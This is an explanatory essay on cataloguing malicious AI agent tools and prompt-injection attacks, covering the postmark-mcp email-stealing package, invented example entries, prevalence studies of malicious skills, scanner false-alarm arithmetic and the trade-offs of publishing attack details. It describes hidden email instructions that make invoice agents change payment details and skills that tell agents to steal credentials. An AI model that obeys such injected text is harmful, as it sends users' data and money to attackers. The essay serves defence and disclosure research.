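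According to Cybersecurity Help's *First malicious MCP server discovered stealing emails via rogue Postmark-MCP package*, a developer with the alias "phanpak" uploaded the copy on 15 September to npm, a public library of JavaScript packages. Koi Security, which discovered the attack, found that versions 1.0.0 to 1.0.15 worked properly. Version 1.0.16, released on 17 September, added one line of code that secretly sent a copy of every email to the developer's server.

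Koi's report came out on 25 September, as Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious AI Agent Server Reportedly Steals Emails* notes. The developer never replied to Koi but quickly deleted the package from npm, according to Security Boulevard's *Malicious MCP Server Found Quietly Stealing Emails* (2025). By then people had downloaded it 1,643 times, and installed copies kept sending emails out after the deletion.

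Suppose three companies report this tool separately. One notices a strange address in its mail logs, another finds the extra line in the code, and the third knows only that a customer's invoice leaked. The same address appears in the logs and the code, so the map's editors can merge the first two reports. The third stays linked as a possible match until that company works out which tool and version it used. The editors then run the file in an isolated environment to confirm what it does, and write one entry that links to all three reports.

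That entry should give the tool's publisher and version as well as its name, because blocking "postmark-mcp" by name alone could also block Postmark's genuine project. It should also include the file's hash, which identifies the exact copy even if someone uploads it again under another name. The editors should save the file before contacting the publisher, since Koi suspected that the developer had deleted the package to remove evidence.

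Snyk's *Malicious Package Affecting postmark-mcp package, versions >=1.0.16* (2025) is a real entry for this tool, published the day after Koi's report. It has no CVE number. Snyk, a security company, advises anyone who has used the package since mid-September to uninstall it, replace any credentials sent through it, and search their email logs for the outside address.

### One entry of each kind

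This invented tool entry concerns an MCP server that matches invoices to suppliers.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Name | Example Invoice Matcher |
| Publisher | The account "example-ledger-tools", unconnected with the accounting company it imitates |
| Version | 2.3.1 |
| File hash | The full SHA-256 value of the file (omitted here) |
| Permissions | Reads email and the accounts folder, connects to any internet address |
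| Observed behaviour | Sends each new supplier's bank details to an outside server |
| Evidence | Network logs from two companies and one isolated run by the editors |
| Verdict | Malicious. Version 2.3.0: reviewed, nothing found |
| Expiry | 2.3.1: none. 2.3.0: 1 March 2027, or the next release if sooner |
| What to do | Remove it, replace the email password, check recent changes to bank details |

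A tool's permissions show how much damage it could do, but they aren't enough on their own to classify it as dangerous. In *After the Party*, Xiong and Zhang (2026) studied ClawHub, the public registry of skills for the open-source agent OpenClaw. A skill is an installable package of instructions, sometimes with code, that teaches an agent how to do something. About 85% of the skills they could read contained signs of at least one powerful capability, most often running commands or using the network, so a map that marked all of these as dangerous would be useless.

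The verdict also has to separate malicious tools from vulnerable ones. GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Dbt-Mcp package* records a flaw in an MCP server that wrote users' database queries and credentials unencrypted to a log file if they had turned on file logging. The flaw seems accidental. The distinction matters because users can often update a vulnerable tool or change a setting, but if they have used a malicious one they have to assume that an attacker already has their data.

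The second invented entry describes a prompt, without the text of the attack.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Attack class | Prompt injection that changes payment details |
| Where it was placed | In an email, as text that a human reader can't see |
| Systems affected | Example Invoice Agent 4.2. Two other email agents ignored it |
| Conditions | The agent reads messages from strangers and can save notes to its memory |
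| Detection rule | Flag any email that contains invisible text and mentions bank details |
| Test | Send an email with a hidden, harmless request to save a code word. The agent fails if the word appears in its memory |
| Evidence | Four reports, and 6 successes in 20 replays on version 4.2 |
| Expiry | Retest when the agent's model or filters change |

The list of affected systems should include only those that someone has tested, and should give their versions. Pustozerova and colleagues describe how to tell whether a vulnerability found in one agent also exists in others as an open research question. The entry should also name the two agents that ignored the email, because their developers may have a defence worth copying.

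### What exists in 2026

Existing collections each cover part of this. MITRE ATLAS is the most established. It lists attackers' techniques, each backed by published research or a documented incident, according to CyberDefenders' *MITRE ATLAS*. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) describes a "maturity" field, which separates techniques that work in a research setting from those with stronger evidence. Cunningham and Dotter (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, say MITRE now updates ATLAS monthly and has started to publish rapid reports on major events.

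The Center for Threat-Informed Defense (2026), a research centre at MITRE, applied ATLAS to incidents involving OpenClaw. It matched each step of the attacks to an ATLAS technique and looked for techniques the attackers needed. Defenders can use these findings to decide which step to block. But ATLAS covers methods, so a company can't use it to check whether a particular version of a tool is safe.

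OWASP, a non-profit organisation for software security, has an even broader list, the Top 10 for Agentic Applications, which groups threats into ten classes. OWASP (2025) links these classes to real incidents, such as EchoLeak for the hijacking of an agent's goal. OWASP also keeps a tracker of agent exploits and incidents, and anyone can propose an addition on GitHub. In May 2026 a contributor proposed adding three incidents with agents that handle cryptocurrency, and pointed out that every existing entry was about programming tools or general agents (ppcvote, 2026, *ASI Tracker*). The tracker's coverage therefore depends on who contributes. OWASP's quarterly round-up of exploits is slower to include new attacks. Claw Times notes that the edition for the first quarter of 2026 left out everything after 11 April, so those attacks had to wait for the next edition.

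Lists of individual dangerous tools come mostly from security companies. The company Island, for example, published a list of repositories and file hashes with its study of FakeGit, a campaign that used fake GitHub projects to spread password-stealing software. Help Net Security's *AI agents tricked into recommending malicious GitHub repositories* (2026) reports that more than 800 of the projects posed as skills or MCP servers. Claude Code, Gemini and ChatGPT all found some of them during ordinary searches, and when Island asked for a free Walmart MCP server, Gemini and ChatGPT both recommended a malicious one as their first choice. An agent that checked a shared map of dangerous tools before making a recommendation could have avoided this if the map already included the tool.

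PromptIntel, created by the security researcher Thomas Roccia, is the closest thing to a shared map of dangerous prompts. According to Filigran, a company whose software imports its data, an entry can include the raw text of a malicious prompt, its category, the type of threat, tags and a detection rule. Smaller collections vary in quality. The *Curated prompt injection attack database for defensive AI security research* started with more than 3,900 prompts from many sources and kept about a third of them.

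| Collection | What it holds | Size | Maintainer, updates and access |
|---|---|---|---|
| MITRE ATLAS | Attack techniques, cases and defences | 170 techniques, 57 case studies | MITRE, monthly, open data |
| OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications | Classes of threat | 10 | OWASP, first published December 2025, open |
| *GenAI & Agentic AI Security Incidents* | Public incidents, matched to ATLAS and OWASP classes | More than 7,000 | Independent website, open |
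| ClawHub's scan results | Results from three scanners for each skill | 61,990 skills with all three results | ClawHub, shown on its listings |
| FakeGit list | Malicious repositories and file hashes | About 7,600 repositories in the campaign | Island, July 2026, open |
| Curated prompt database | Attack prompts, sorted by technique | About 1,300 | Python package, open |

The ATLAS figures come from EC-Council, a training company. Its count of 170 techniques probably includes sub-techniques, because the September 2025 version of ATLAS had 66 techniques and 46 sub-techniques.

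There are far more tools than any of these collections covers. *Understanding the Hierarchical Structure and Functional Landscape of the Model Context Protocol* (2026) gathered 414,733 records from 17 MCP marketplaces, but the marketplaces overlap, and many records don't correspond to a running server that is open to the internet. In July 2026, *Exposed by Design* (2026) found about 640 live servers from public sources and fully tested 414 of them. It calls the 640 a conservative lower bound and mentions an outside estimate of over 21,000 endpoints. A map will never cover every tool, so its editors have to choose which ones to cover first.

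### How common are malicious tools?

The most careful study so far is by Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Mention This to the User*. In January 2026 they collected 98,380 skills from two websites that index skills on GitHub, and then narrowed them down in three steps:

1. They searched the code and instructions for 14 suspicious patterns, with help from a language model for the instructions. This left 4,287 skills.
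2. They ran each of these in an isolated environment that contained fake passwords and keys, for up to 60 seconds at a time. In this step 762 skills did something suspicious, such as contacting an undocumented server.
3. Two researchers independently reviewed all 762 and confirmed 157 as malicious.

One skill, "math-calculator", opened a hidden connection that gave an attacker control of the user's machine. A single attacker, who imitated well-known brands, made over half of the 157 skills. The researchers labelled 632 harmful features in these skills, 84% of them in the plain-language instruction files. Ordinary malware scanners look mainly at code, so they would miss many of these features.

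The 157 are only 0.16% of the skills, and the true share is higher. The researchers checked 413 of the 4,130 unconfirmed skills, which had looked suspicious but passed the second and third steps. About 2% were attacks they had missed, which suggests around 80 more in total. Another 93% contained triggers that had not activated within 60 seconds. If the same proportion holds for all the unconfirmed skills, about 3,850 contain behaviour that nobody has seen. Some of it may be harmless, but these skills far outnumber the 157 confirmed ones. All 157 were removed from the websites, which is weak evidence for the findings because a website's operators may remove whatever security researchers ask them to. The researchers nevertheless treat the removals as independent confirmation.

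Other studies found a far higher share. Koi examined 2,857 skills on ClawHub in early 2026 and found that 341 of them, or 12%, were malicious (The Hacker News, *Researchers Find 341 Malicious ClawHub Skills Stealing Data from OpenClaw Users*, 2026). *SKILLLITE* (2026) repeats Cisco's estimate of over 800 malicious skills, roughly 20% of the registry.

These results can all be correct. ClawHub was small at the time, and anyone with a week-old GitHub account could upload to it. One campaign accounted for 335 of Koi's 341 malicious skills. By June ClawHub had 65,175 listings, and the same 341 skills would have made up 0.5% of them. Each percentage describes one registry in one month and is weak evidence about agent tools in general.

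Accidental flaws are a separate problem, and probably a larger one. For *Carried-Over and Agent-Native Threats in the Supply Chain of LLM Agent Skills*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) scanned all 48,682 skills in a March 2026 snapshot of ClawHub. Among skills whose outside software components they could identify, about half relied on a component with a known vulnerability, but an agent's input could reach the vulnerable part in only 3% of the affected skills. Flaws in the skills' own code were rarer but much more serious. The researchers confirmed 315 skills in which an agent's input could reach code that runs commands, and they exploited 21 of the 22 such flaws they tested in an isolated environment.

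A map that copied every alert about a vulnerable component would make the 315 serious cases hard to find among thousands that matter little. The evidence field should record whether anyone has shown that an agent can trigger the flaw.

### The false-alarm problem

Suppose the map's editors scan 10,000 tools, of which 100 are malicious. Their scanner catches 90% of the malicious tools and wrongly flags 2% of the others. It correctly flags 90 tools and wrongly flags 198 (2% of 9,900). Only 90 of the 288 flags, or 31%, are right, even though the scanner seems accurate.

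The result depends heavily on what share of the tools is malicious. In the next table, the same scanner checks 10,000 tools at each share. The first share is close to the one Liu and colleagues confirmed, and the last is close to the one Koi found.

| Share of tools that are malicious | Correct flags | False alarms | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.16% | 14 | 200 | 7% |
| 1% | 90 | 198 | 31% |
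| 12% | 1,080 | 176 | 86% |

If a company tests its scanner on a registry in the middle of an attack, the results will be impressive, but most of the scanner's flags will be wrong on an ordinary registry.

Real scanners do worse than the one in the example. Xiong and Zhang compared the three scanners on ClawHub with two human reviewers' judgements. The scanner that was best at finding problems uses a language model. It caught 61% of the skills that the reviewers thought deserved a closer look, and wrongly flagged 19% of the others. If those rates held for the example's 10,000 tools, 100 of them malicious, it would correctly flag 61 tools and wrongly flag about 1,850, so only 3% of its flags would be right.

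In the study, 67% of this scanner's flags were right. The difference comes mostly from the sample, since the reviewers thought 69 of its 180 skills deserved a closer look. They were also looking for anything that might need human attention, which is a lower bar than malice. Both points make it risky to apply the study's rates elsewhere, and they show why a scanner's advertised accuracy means little without a description of the sample it was tested on.

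Results from different scanners are hard to combine because the scanners often disagree. Of the 61,990 skills that all three scanners checked, at least one scanner flagged 24,148, but all three flagged only 446. Requiring all three to agree would miss most of the real problems, while accepting any single flag would mark more than a third of the registry as dangerous. The reviewers also thought that roughly 24% of the skills no scanner had flagged deserved a closer look.

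A better approach is to run a different kind of test on whatever the scanner flags. If the second test also caught 90% of malicious tools and wrongly flagged 2% of harmless ones, running it on the 288 flagged tools would leave the editors with 81 correct flags and about 4 false alarms. That means 95% of the remaining flags would be correct. This works only if the second test makes different mistakes from the first. Running the tool and watching what it does is a good choice after a scan of the text, and it is roughly what Liu and colleagues did. However, the two tests together would miss 19 of the 100 malicious tools.

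### Review, appeal and expiry

Many of the skills that looked suspicious when Liu and colleagues ran them turned out to be legitimate security tools, such as password managers and programs for testing a company's own defences. These tools handle credentials and probe networks as part of their normal use. Labelling them malicious would wrongly accuse their developers, so a person has to review a tool before it is labelled malicious on the map.

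Li and colleagues needed about two person-months to label 3,428 flagged cases. At that pace, reviewing the 24,148 skills flagged by at least one of ClawHub's scanners would take about 14 person-months, and the registry nearly doubled in the three months before June. Editors could start with the most popular tools, since the top tenth of ClawHub's skills received 47% of all downloads. They should also review any tool with a credible report against it, even if few people use it, as with postmark-mcp, which had fewer than 2,000 downloads.

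Readers also need to know what kind of review took place. Xiong and Zhang suggest that registries show which version was reviewed, when, and whether the review was an automatic scan, a check of the listing's details or an inspection by a person. Files that nobody could read should stay marked "unknown". If a map treated them as clean, attackers would benefit from uploading files that scanners can't open.

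Publishers need a way to appeal because expert reviewers make mistakes. When two researchers on Li and colleagues' team independently judged the same possible code flaws, their agreement was only moderate to good (0.62 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance). Someone other than the original reviewer should decide the appeal, and the publisher should see enough of the evidence to respond to it. People whose names an attacker has used, such as the makers of the genuine Postmark project, also need to be able to appeal.

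An attacker can also appeal just to gain time, so the warning should stay up during an appeal if someone has seen the tool do harm. If the only evidence is an automatic flag, the editors should mark the verdict as disputed and tell readers that no person has confirmed it.

Expiry dates matter most for verdicts that a tool is safe. Help Net Security's *One in four MCP servers opens AI agent security to code execution* (2026) explains that an MCP server with its version set to "latest" fetches any new release each time the agent loads it, so a tool that passed review on Monday can run different code on Tuesday without anyone installing anything. Skills are usually plain files that stay the same until someone updates them, but a registry may offer a changed version to new users. In August 2026, TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* described attackers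 who copied existing skills on the registry skills.sh, waited until the copies had many downloads, and then added instructions to steal credentials. One family of these skills had more than 1.7 million installs, although one person may account for several.

A finding that a file is malicious should not expire, because the file will never become harmless. The registry's owner removed the skills from skills.sh, but users still have to delete their own copies, and a company that finds one a year later needs the entry to recognise it. Zorz (2026), in *AI coding agents are installing MCP servers that will never be patched*, reports that coding agents install abandoned MCP servers that appeared in their training data and have serious flaws nobody is fixing. Entries for these servers also have to stay up, because the publishers are gone and won't fix them.

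When a favourable verdict expires, it should become "unknown" until someone reviews the tool again. The map also needs its own dated copies of the evidence. While Xiong and Zhang were doing their study, the public archive of ClawHub's skills went offline and the registry stopped showing users' comments, so links to either would have stopped working.

### Why tool entries last longer than prompt entries

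dogesec, which publishes tools for sharing threat information, objected to storing prompts as literal STIX patterns because an attacker can reword a prompt in seconds and the pattern will no longer match. It prefers to store rules written for NOVA, an open-source system. Nova-Hunting's *Nova Rules Collection* describes NOVA as combining keywords, similarity of meaning and evaluation by a language model. A NOVA rule can match a request to change bank details even if the wording is new.

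Broader rules cause more false alarms, which are a bigger problem when screening prompts than when screening tools. A company may install a few dozen tools a year, but its agents may read a million emails. If 100 of those emails are malicious, a rule that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest produces 90 correct flags and about 1,000 false alarms. Holding 1,000 genuine emails for review would annoy many customers.

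Tools are easier to identify because a malicious tool needs an account to publish it, users who trust it and usually a server to receive the stolen data. These are harder to replace than the tool's hash, which changes if the attacker alters a single character. To repeat the Postmark attack, the developer would have needed a new package, probably a new alias, and time to gather users again. The 7,600 repositories in the FakeGit campaign looked different but all delivered the same family of malware, so a defender who could recognise that malware did not need to know every repository.

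The advantage is smaller for skills than for MCP servers. Most of the harmful features that Liu and colleagues found were written instructions, which are easy to reword. New accounts are also easy to get, and the people behind FakeGit used about 6,600 of them. An entry for a malicious skill should record what the skill makes an agent do and where the data goes, since these are harder to change than the wording.

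For prompts, a test is likely to stay useful longer than a detection rule. A company that emails its own agent a harmless hidden request learns whether the agent obeys strangers' emails, whatever wording the next attacker uses. SAFE's draft takes a similar approach, with a planned catalogue that the Linux Foundation says could include reusable tests as well as detection rules. Editors should write new versions as old tests become outdated, because a developer could train an agent to pass one particular test without fixing the underlying weakness.

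## Does publishing the map protect more people than it helps attack?

If the map is public, attackers can search it too. An entry on how a hidden instruction took over someone's invoice agent could help a bank protect its own agent, but it could also help a thief attack one. People in software security have debated for decades whether to publish vulnerabilities, and some of their evidence applies to agents. Whether publishing an entry does more good than harm depends heavily on the kind of entry, because a warning about a malicious tool helps attackers much less than the full text of a working prompt.

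### The case for publication

Many companies build agents on the same few models and connect them to the same kinds of tools, so a failure at one company is likely to recur at others. AIUC's founders argue in a commentary for SC Media that no company can learn about every possible failure from its own agents, and that staying silent about failures gives attackers more chances to reuse weaknesses already found. They want companies to publish enough detail for others to test their own agents. AIUC insures companies against such failures and would benefit from the data, but the argument doesn't depend on that.

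Attackers also share methods already. Longpre and colleagues note that people post many jailbreaks on social media, sometimes irresponsibly, partly because the proper reporting channels are hard to find. The website Jailbreak Chat let visitors vote for their favourites. If criminals can find an attack in an afternoon, leaving it off the map mainly hides it from defenders who aren't searching for it.

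Publicity puts pressure on vendors. A developer can leave a private report in a queue for months, but that is harder once its customers can read the entry and ask about it. The publisher of a malicious tool won't care about the pressure, but the registry that hosts the tool probably will.

Finally, outsiders can check a public map. Security companies sell threat intelligence, which includes lists of internet addresses and files that attackers use. The leading services charge about $100,000 to $650,000 a year and forbid subscribers to share the data. Bouwman, Griffioen and colleagues (2020) could study two of them for *A different cup of TI?* only because one of the team became an intern at a subscriber. Nobody had independently examined such services before, so buyers had largely had to trust the sellers.

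### The case against

An information hazard is true information that can cause harm when it spreads. The most obvious one on the map is a working attack prompt. An attacker can use a published prompt just by pasting it into an email, whereas exploiting an ordinary software flaw usually takes some programming, even after someone has described the flaw.

MLCommons, a consortium that develops tests for AI systems, measured how well models resist known jailbreaks (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026, *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*). To avoid helping attackers, it withheld the prompts, the templates and the code that generates them. The team's criterion is whether a publication only documents a weakness or makes it much easier to exploit.

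Defenders may have no fix to install when an attack is published. Security researcher Jacob Krell told Infosecurity Magazine that when an agent finds and uses access it shouldn't have, "there's no patch to issue". For open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, the developer cannot replace every copy even if it trains a better version. Maple and colleagues cite earlier research in which strings of text optimised against some models also worked on others, so an entry about one product may also help people attack its competitors.

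Attackers can use the map to improve their attacks. If it includes detection rules, they can privately test each new prompt against the rules until one gets through. According to Bouwman and colleagues, sellers of threat intelligence try to prevent this by vetting their customers, so that attackers can't easily see that they have been detected. Developers can also exploit the map by training a model to refuse the published prompts and then announcing a better score.

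The last group at risk is honest tool makers. A small developer can lose its users over a false entry before anyone hears an appeal, and large companies can be listed by mistake too. In *Reading the Tea Leaves*, Li, Dunn and colleagues compared dozens of lists of malicious internet addresses and found addresses belonging to GitHub, Dropbox and Bing on them. A company that automatically blocked every listed address would have cut its staff off from services they used every day.

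### A break-even test

Some of these arguments fit into a simple calculation. Suppose attackers make 1,000 attempts with a particular method, and all of them would succeed if nobody knew about it. Publishing an entry changes three things:

- attempts rise by a factor *R*;
- a share *c* of defenders apply the entry;
- the entry stops a share *e* of the attempts against those defenders.

The entry stops a share *c* × *e* of attempts, so a share 1 − *ce* still succeeds. Publication therefore multiplies the number of successful attacks by *R*(1 − *ce*). It lowers harm only if this factor is below 1, which means *R* must be below 1 ÷ (1 − *ce*).

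With illustrative values of *c* = 0.6 and *e* = 0.8, the break-even *R* is 1 ÷ 0.52, or 1.92, so publication lowers harm if attempts rise by less than 92%. If the entry stops only 30% of attempts (*e* = 0.3), the break-even *R* falls to 1 ÷ 0.82, or 1.22, and a 25% rise in attempts is enough to make publication harmful. Publishing an entry could lower harm in the first week and raise it later, once attackers have reworded their prompts to avoid the published rule.

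Publishing an entry can reduce successful attacks overall but increase them for some defenders. Suppose *R* is 1.5, *c* is 0.6 and *e* is 0.8. Successful attacks fall from 1,000 to 780. Defenders who apply the entry suffer 180 instead of 600, but those who don't, including people who never heard of the map, suffer 600 instead of 400, a 50% increase. This second group is likely to include small companies without a security team.

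The model assumes that attackers choose their targets at random. If they can tell who has applied the entry and attack only the others, every attempt succeeds, and publication raises harm whenever *R* is above 1. The model also treats every successful attack as equally harmful, and leaves out false listings, the burden of applying entries, and any fix that a vendor makes because of the publicity. It compares publication only with silence, though defenders could share a warning privately instead.

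Timing also matters, because attackers may react within days while defenders take months. In another invented example, attackers would succeed 100 times a month without publication, and the entry stops 80% of attempts against anyone who applies it.

| Month | *R* | *c* | Successful attacks | Total so far | Total without publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0.2 | 252 | 252 | 100 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.5 | 120 | 372 | 200 |
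| 3 | 1 | 0.6 | 52 | 424 | 300 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.6 | 52 | 476 | 400 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.6 | 52 | 528 | 500 |
| 6 | 1 | 0.6 | 52 | 580 | 600 |

Publishing the entry does more harm than good in total over the first five months, and the total benefit overtakes the harm in the sixth. If attackers found a way round the entry at the end of month three, the benefit would never make up for the early harm. The case for publication is therefore stronger for entries that stay useful longer, which favours entries about tools over entries about prompts.

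### Does publicity make vendors act faster?

*An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2010), part of the best-known research on this question, concluded that disclosure makes vendors release patches sooner, but the evidence is less straightforward than that conclusion suggests.

*Does public disclosure of vulnerabilities improve vendor response?* (2016), a blog post, reanalysed the team's data, which it says cover vulnerabilities from 2001 to 2003. In the raw figures, vendors took longer to patch publicly disclosed vulnerabilities than those disclosed only to them. The post suggests this is because people tend to report the most dangerous flaws privately, and vendors fix those first. After adjusting for severity, year and type of vendor, it concludes that privately disclosed flaws took 35% longer to patch on average, which would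 support the popular belief that publicity speeds up patching.

But the post seems to misread its own model. The model is a Cox regression, which here estimates the rate at which patches are released, so a positive coefficient means that a patch comes sooner. The other results make sense only on this reading, since the coefficient is positive for severe flaws and negative for small vendors. The average effect of private disclosure is also positive, so the model suggests that vendors patched privately reported flaws at a rate about 35% *higher*, which agrees with the raw figures. The model explains little of the variation (its R² is 0.15), and the post gives no margin of error for the 35%, so this is weak evidence either way.

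Private reports may also work because the vendor expects publication to follow. *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* models a public body that gives the vendor a protected period in which to release a patch. The length of that period influences how quickly the vendor works and how good the patch is. A vendor that meets the deadline appears in the data as a success for private disclosure, although the prospect of publicity may have made it hurry.

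For agents, how much this pressure helps depends on who can make the repair. The developer of a hosted agent can change a filter once and protect every customer, so *c* could approach 1 within a day without the customers doing anything. Pressure on such a developer helps a lot. It doesn't help when the publisher of an abandoned MCP server has disappeared, and it helps little when the fault lies in how thousands of companies have set up their agents.

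### How much do attacks rise?

*Investigating Zero-Day Attacks* (Bilge and Dumitras, 2013) provides the most direct evidence on *R*. A zero-day attack exploits a vulnerability before its public disclosure. The researchers used records from 11 million computers whose owners ran Symantec's security software and had agreed to share data. They identified malicious files that exploited known vulnerabilities, then searched a history of about 300 million downloaded files to see when each malicious file first appeared. A malicious file downloaded before the disclosure date counted as a zero-day attack.

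The researchers found 18 such vulnerabilities, disclosed between 2008 and 2011. After disclosure, attacks that exploited them increased up to 100,000-fold. Attackers were also quick to exploit newly disclosed flaws in general. Of the vulnerabilities whose first exploitation the researchers tracked, 42% had exploits in circulation within 30 days of disclosure.

If *R* were 100,000, defenders would have to stop more than 99.999% of attempts to pass the break-even test. That figure is unsuitable for the test because it is the largest increase the researchers observed, and it counts distinct malicious files, not victims. One attacker can produce thousands of slightly different files. The method could also miss files that attackers had used and dropped before disclosure, because it relied on antivirus signatures, which vendors usually write after disclosure.

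What matters most is how widely attackers already use a method. Fifteen of the 18 zero-day attacks had reached fewer than 1,000 of the 11 million computers. When only a few people use a method, almost any publicity multiplies the number of attempts. Suppose 50 attackers know a technique and publication attracts 500 more. If they all make the same number of attempts, *R* is 11, well above either break-even value. If 5,000 attackers already know it, the same 500 newcomers make *R* 1.1, which is below both. Editors should ask how widely a method is already used before publishing it.

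The study also shows the harm that secrecy does. The zero-day attacks lasted 312 days on average, and the longest lasted about 30 months. One of the vulnerabilities let the Conficker worm infect around 370,000 computers over more than two months before anyone detected it. Before the study, nobody knew that 11 of the 18 vulnerabilities had been exploited before disclosure. If defenders had known about these flaws earlier, they could at least have switched off the affected feature.

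More recent data suggest that some attackers are active shortly before a flaw is publicly disclosed. GreyNoise's *Ten Days Before Zero* tracked 147.8 million sessions aimed at 18 vendors' products over 103 days. It found 68 surges in activity that preceded disclosures by a median of 11 days, across 33 CVEs. GreyNoise sells this kind of early warning, and a surge may be general probing of a vendor's products by people who don't yet know the specific flaw. Even if every surge was a real attack, the data would show only that some attackers knew of the flaw before disclosure, while *R* depends on how many more learn of it afterwards.

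These studies cover conventional software, and agents differ in ways that both weaken and strengthen the case for publishing. Software defenders usually get a patch eventually, although Bilge and Dumitras cite a study in which only 65% of the vulnerabilities affecting Windows users had a patch at disclosure. Many agent attacks will never have a patch, which lowers *e*. Copying a prompt also takes less skill than writing an exploit, which probably raises *R*. But a company can sometimes remove an agent's permission to send email in minutes, without waiting for a vendor.

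### What shared threat feeds achieve

Defenders have exchanged lists of dangerous addresses and files for years, and the results are a fair guide to how much a map might cover. Li, Dunn and colleagues collected 47 feeds of internet addresses and eight feeds of file hashes between December 2017 and July 2018. The feeds included public ones, commercial ones and some from a sharing platform run by Facebook.

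The feeds had little in common. Among addresses that scan the internet for weaknesses, 73% appeared in only one feed. For malware, botnets, spam and attempts to exploit vulnerabilities, the figure was over 97%. Bouwman and colleagues found similarly little overlap between two leading vendors at the expensive end of the market. For 22 groups of attackers that both vendors claimed to track, only 2.5% to 4.0% of the indicators appeared in both vendors' data. Those shared indicators reached the second vendor about a month after the first, on average.

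The small overlap between lists is a good argument for a shared map. If two lists of the same size share 4% of their entries, a company that combines them gets almost twice as much information as it had from one. A company that relies on its own experience or on one supplier misses most of what others have seen.

Pooling reports may still leave most threats unlisted. To measure how complete the scanning feeds were, Li, Dunn and colleagues used a network telescope, a block of about 16 million mostly unused internet addresses where nearly all the traffic is unsolicited. In three months it recorded 20.7 million scanners. Pooling the feeds improved coverage, but together they contained less than 2% of those scanners, and only about 10% of the ones that had contacted more than 10,000 of the telescope's addresses. A map of dangerous tools could be more complete, since registries list most tools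 and researchers can collect them, whereas nobody has a list of all the prompts that attackers might send.

The break-even test assumes that defenders who apply an entry do so correctly, which takes staff time. Bouwman and colleagues interviewed 14 security professionals who used paid services, 11 in the Netherlands and three in Japan. The interviewees worried less about missing threats than about wasting analysts' time, and preferred a small, carefully chosen feed to a large, noisy one. The sample is too small to establish what defenders do in general, but it suggests that adding thousands of doubtful entries to a map could lower *c* for every entry.

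The interviews and feeds provide little evidence of how often a listing prevents an attack. An address that appears in a feed three days after an attacker has stopped using it protects nobody, even though the listing is correct. One CrowdStrike executive, quoted by Bouwman and colleagues, claims that once defenders detect an attacker on a single machine, "all of your offensive infrastructure has to be scrapped". If so, sharing would have a large benefit, but the small overlap between vendors' feeds suggests that attackers can often keep using equipment that one vendor has already found.

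### Do published prompts keep working?

For prompts, the size of *R* depends on whether people reuse the prompts they find and whether those prompts still work. Research from 2025 and 2026 offers some evidence on both questions.

*JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) used votes on Jailbreak Chat to estimate which prompts people would choose over time. Individual prompts dominated for a while and then gave way to others. The study assumed that novices would pick prompts with many votes and that experienced users would pick those gaining votes fastest. The result is therefore a simulation, though one based on reasonable assumptions. It shows how attention moved between published prompts, but not how many people used them or what they did with the answers.

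If attackers do behave this way, publishing a prompt on a well-known map could make it popular, as votes did. Defenders would also learn which prompt to expect next. Whether publishing protects more people than it helps attack depends on how much attention the map adds to a prompt that already has plenty.

Maple and colleagues tested whether known jailbreak techniques still work. They gave eight open-weight models 264 harmful requests, 24 in each of 11 categories, first plainly and then rewritten with 11 of these techniques. Although the techniques had been discussed publicly for years, they raised the share of unsafe answers from 11.08% to 18.65%.

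The average combines different results for smaller and larger models. In the three models with 31 billion parameters (weights) or fewer, unsafe answers rose by about 21 points on average. Three of the five larger models gave fewer unsafe answers under attack than to the plain requests. Counting each model equally, the average change across the five larger models was roughly zero.

The study can't show that publication taught developers how to defend the larger models. Maple and colleagues suggest several other explanations. A large model might refuse because it recognises the style of a jailbreak, regardless of what the prompt requests, or it might fail to understand the rewritten request. The automated judge also tended to label safe answers as unsafe. Since the team kept the exact attacks secret, most outsiders can't check how old they were or which ones had stopped working. The tests also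 covered single prompts to models without tools, while a prompt injection against an agent may arrive in several pieces through email, web pages and memory.

If a prompt no longer works against the large hosted models but does work against small models that people run themselves, publishing it in the map puts most of the risk on users who have no developer to repair their copy.

### Which entries pass the test?

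No study has measured *R*, *c* and *e* for the same attack on agents, so the next table is my judgement, based on the arguments and evidence above. It assumes that the editors have confirmed the entry and that everyone can read it.

| Entry | What attackers gain | What defenders can do | Does publication lower harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious tool | They learn that someone has found the tool | Block and remove it | Almost always |
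| Vulnerable tool with a fix | A list of possible targets | Update it | Usually, if most users update quickly |
| Vulnerable tool without a fix | The same list, for longer | Stop using it or limit its access | Only if attacks are already common or users can do without it |
| Attack class with a harmless test | A general idea, often already public | Test their own agents | Usually |
| Detection rule | A way to test new wording | Block known attacks automatically | Depends on how quickly attackers adapt |
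| Full text of a working prompt | A ready-made attack | Train filters and repeat the test exactly | Only if attackers already share it widely |

The malicious email server postmark-mcp is the easiest case. Its developer already knew what the extra line of code did, and other criminals gained little beyond the idea of copying emails. But users learned that they had to remove the package. Even if only 10% of users had read the warning, publication would probably have reduced harm, because *R* was close to 1.

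EchoLeak, the email attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, is a harder case. Publishing the exact email after Microsoft's fix would have done little damage to Copilot's users, but similar wording might work on other email agents. Publishing a harmless test instead would give the developers of those agents most of the benefit.

The break-even test does not suit the worst information hazards, because it adds up likely harms and treats them as interchangeable. Maple and colleagues considered the worst realistic harm from each release and treated every publication as irreversible. They paid particular attention to weapons that can kill indiscriminately, because the need for specialist knowledge is one of the main barriers to using them. An expected drop in successful attacks would not be a good reason to publish a prompt that made an agent supply such knowledge.

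Caution can also keep useful facts from people who protect others. The same team initially had similar concerns about publishing results on child sexual exploitation. Child-safety experts told them that organisations fighting this abuse would benefit from knowing how each model performed, and the team now expects to publish those results in a later version. It will publish them only with margins of error, because a wrong figure would mislead those organisations and unfairly damage a developer.

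## Who should see which parts of the map, and when?

Editors of a danger map can release an entry in stages instead of either publishing it in full or keeping it secret. For example, they can send a developer the text of an attack today, warn the developer's customers tomorrow and publish a summary next month. Software companies already disclose vulnerabilities this way, with mixed results.

### Between secrecy and full publication

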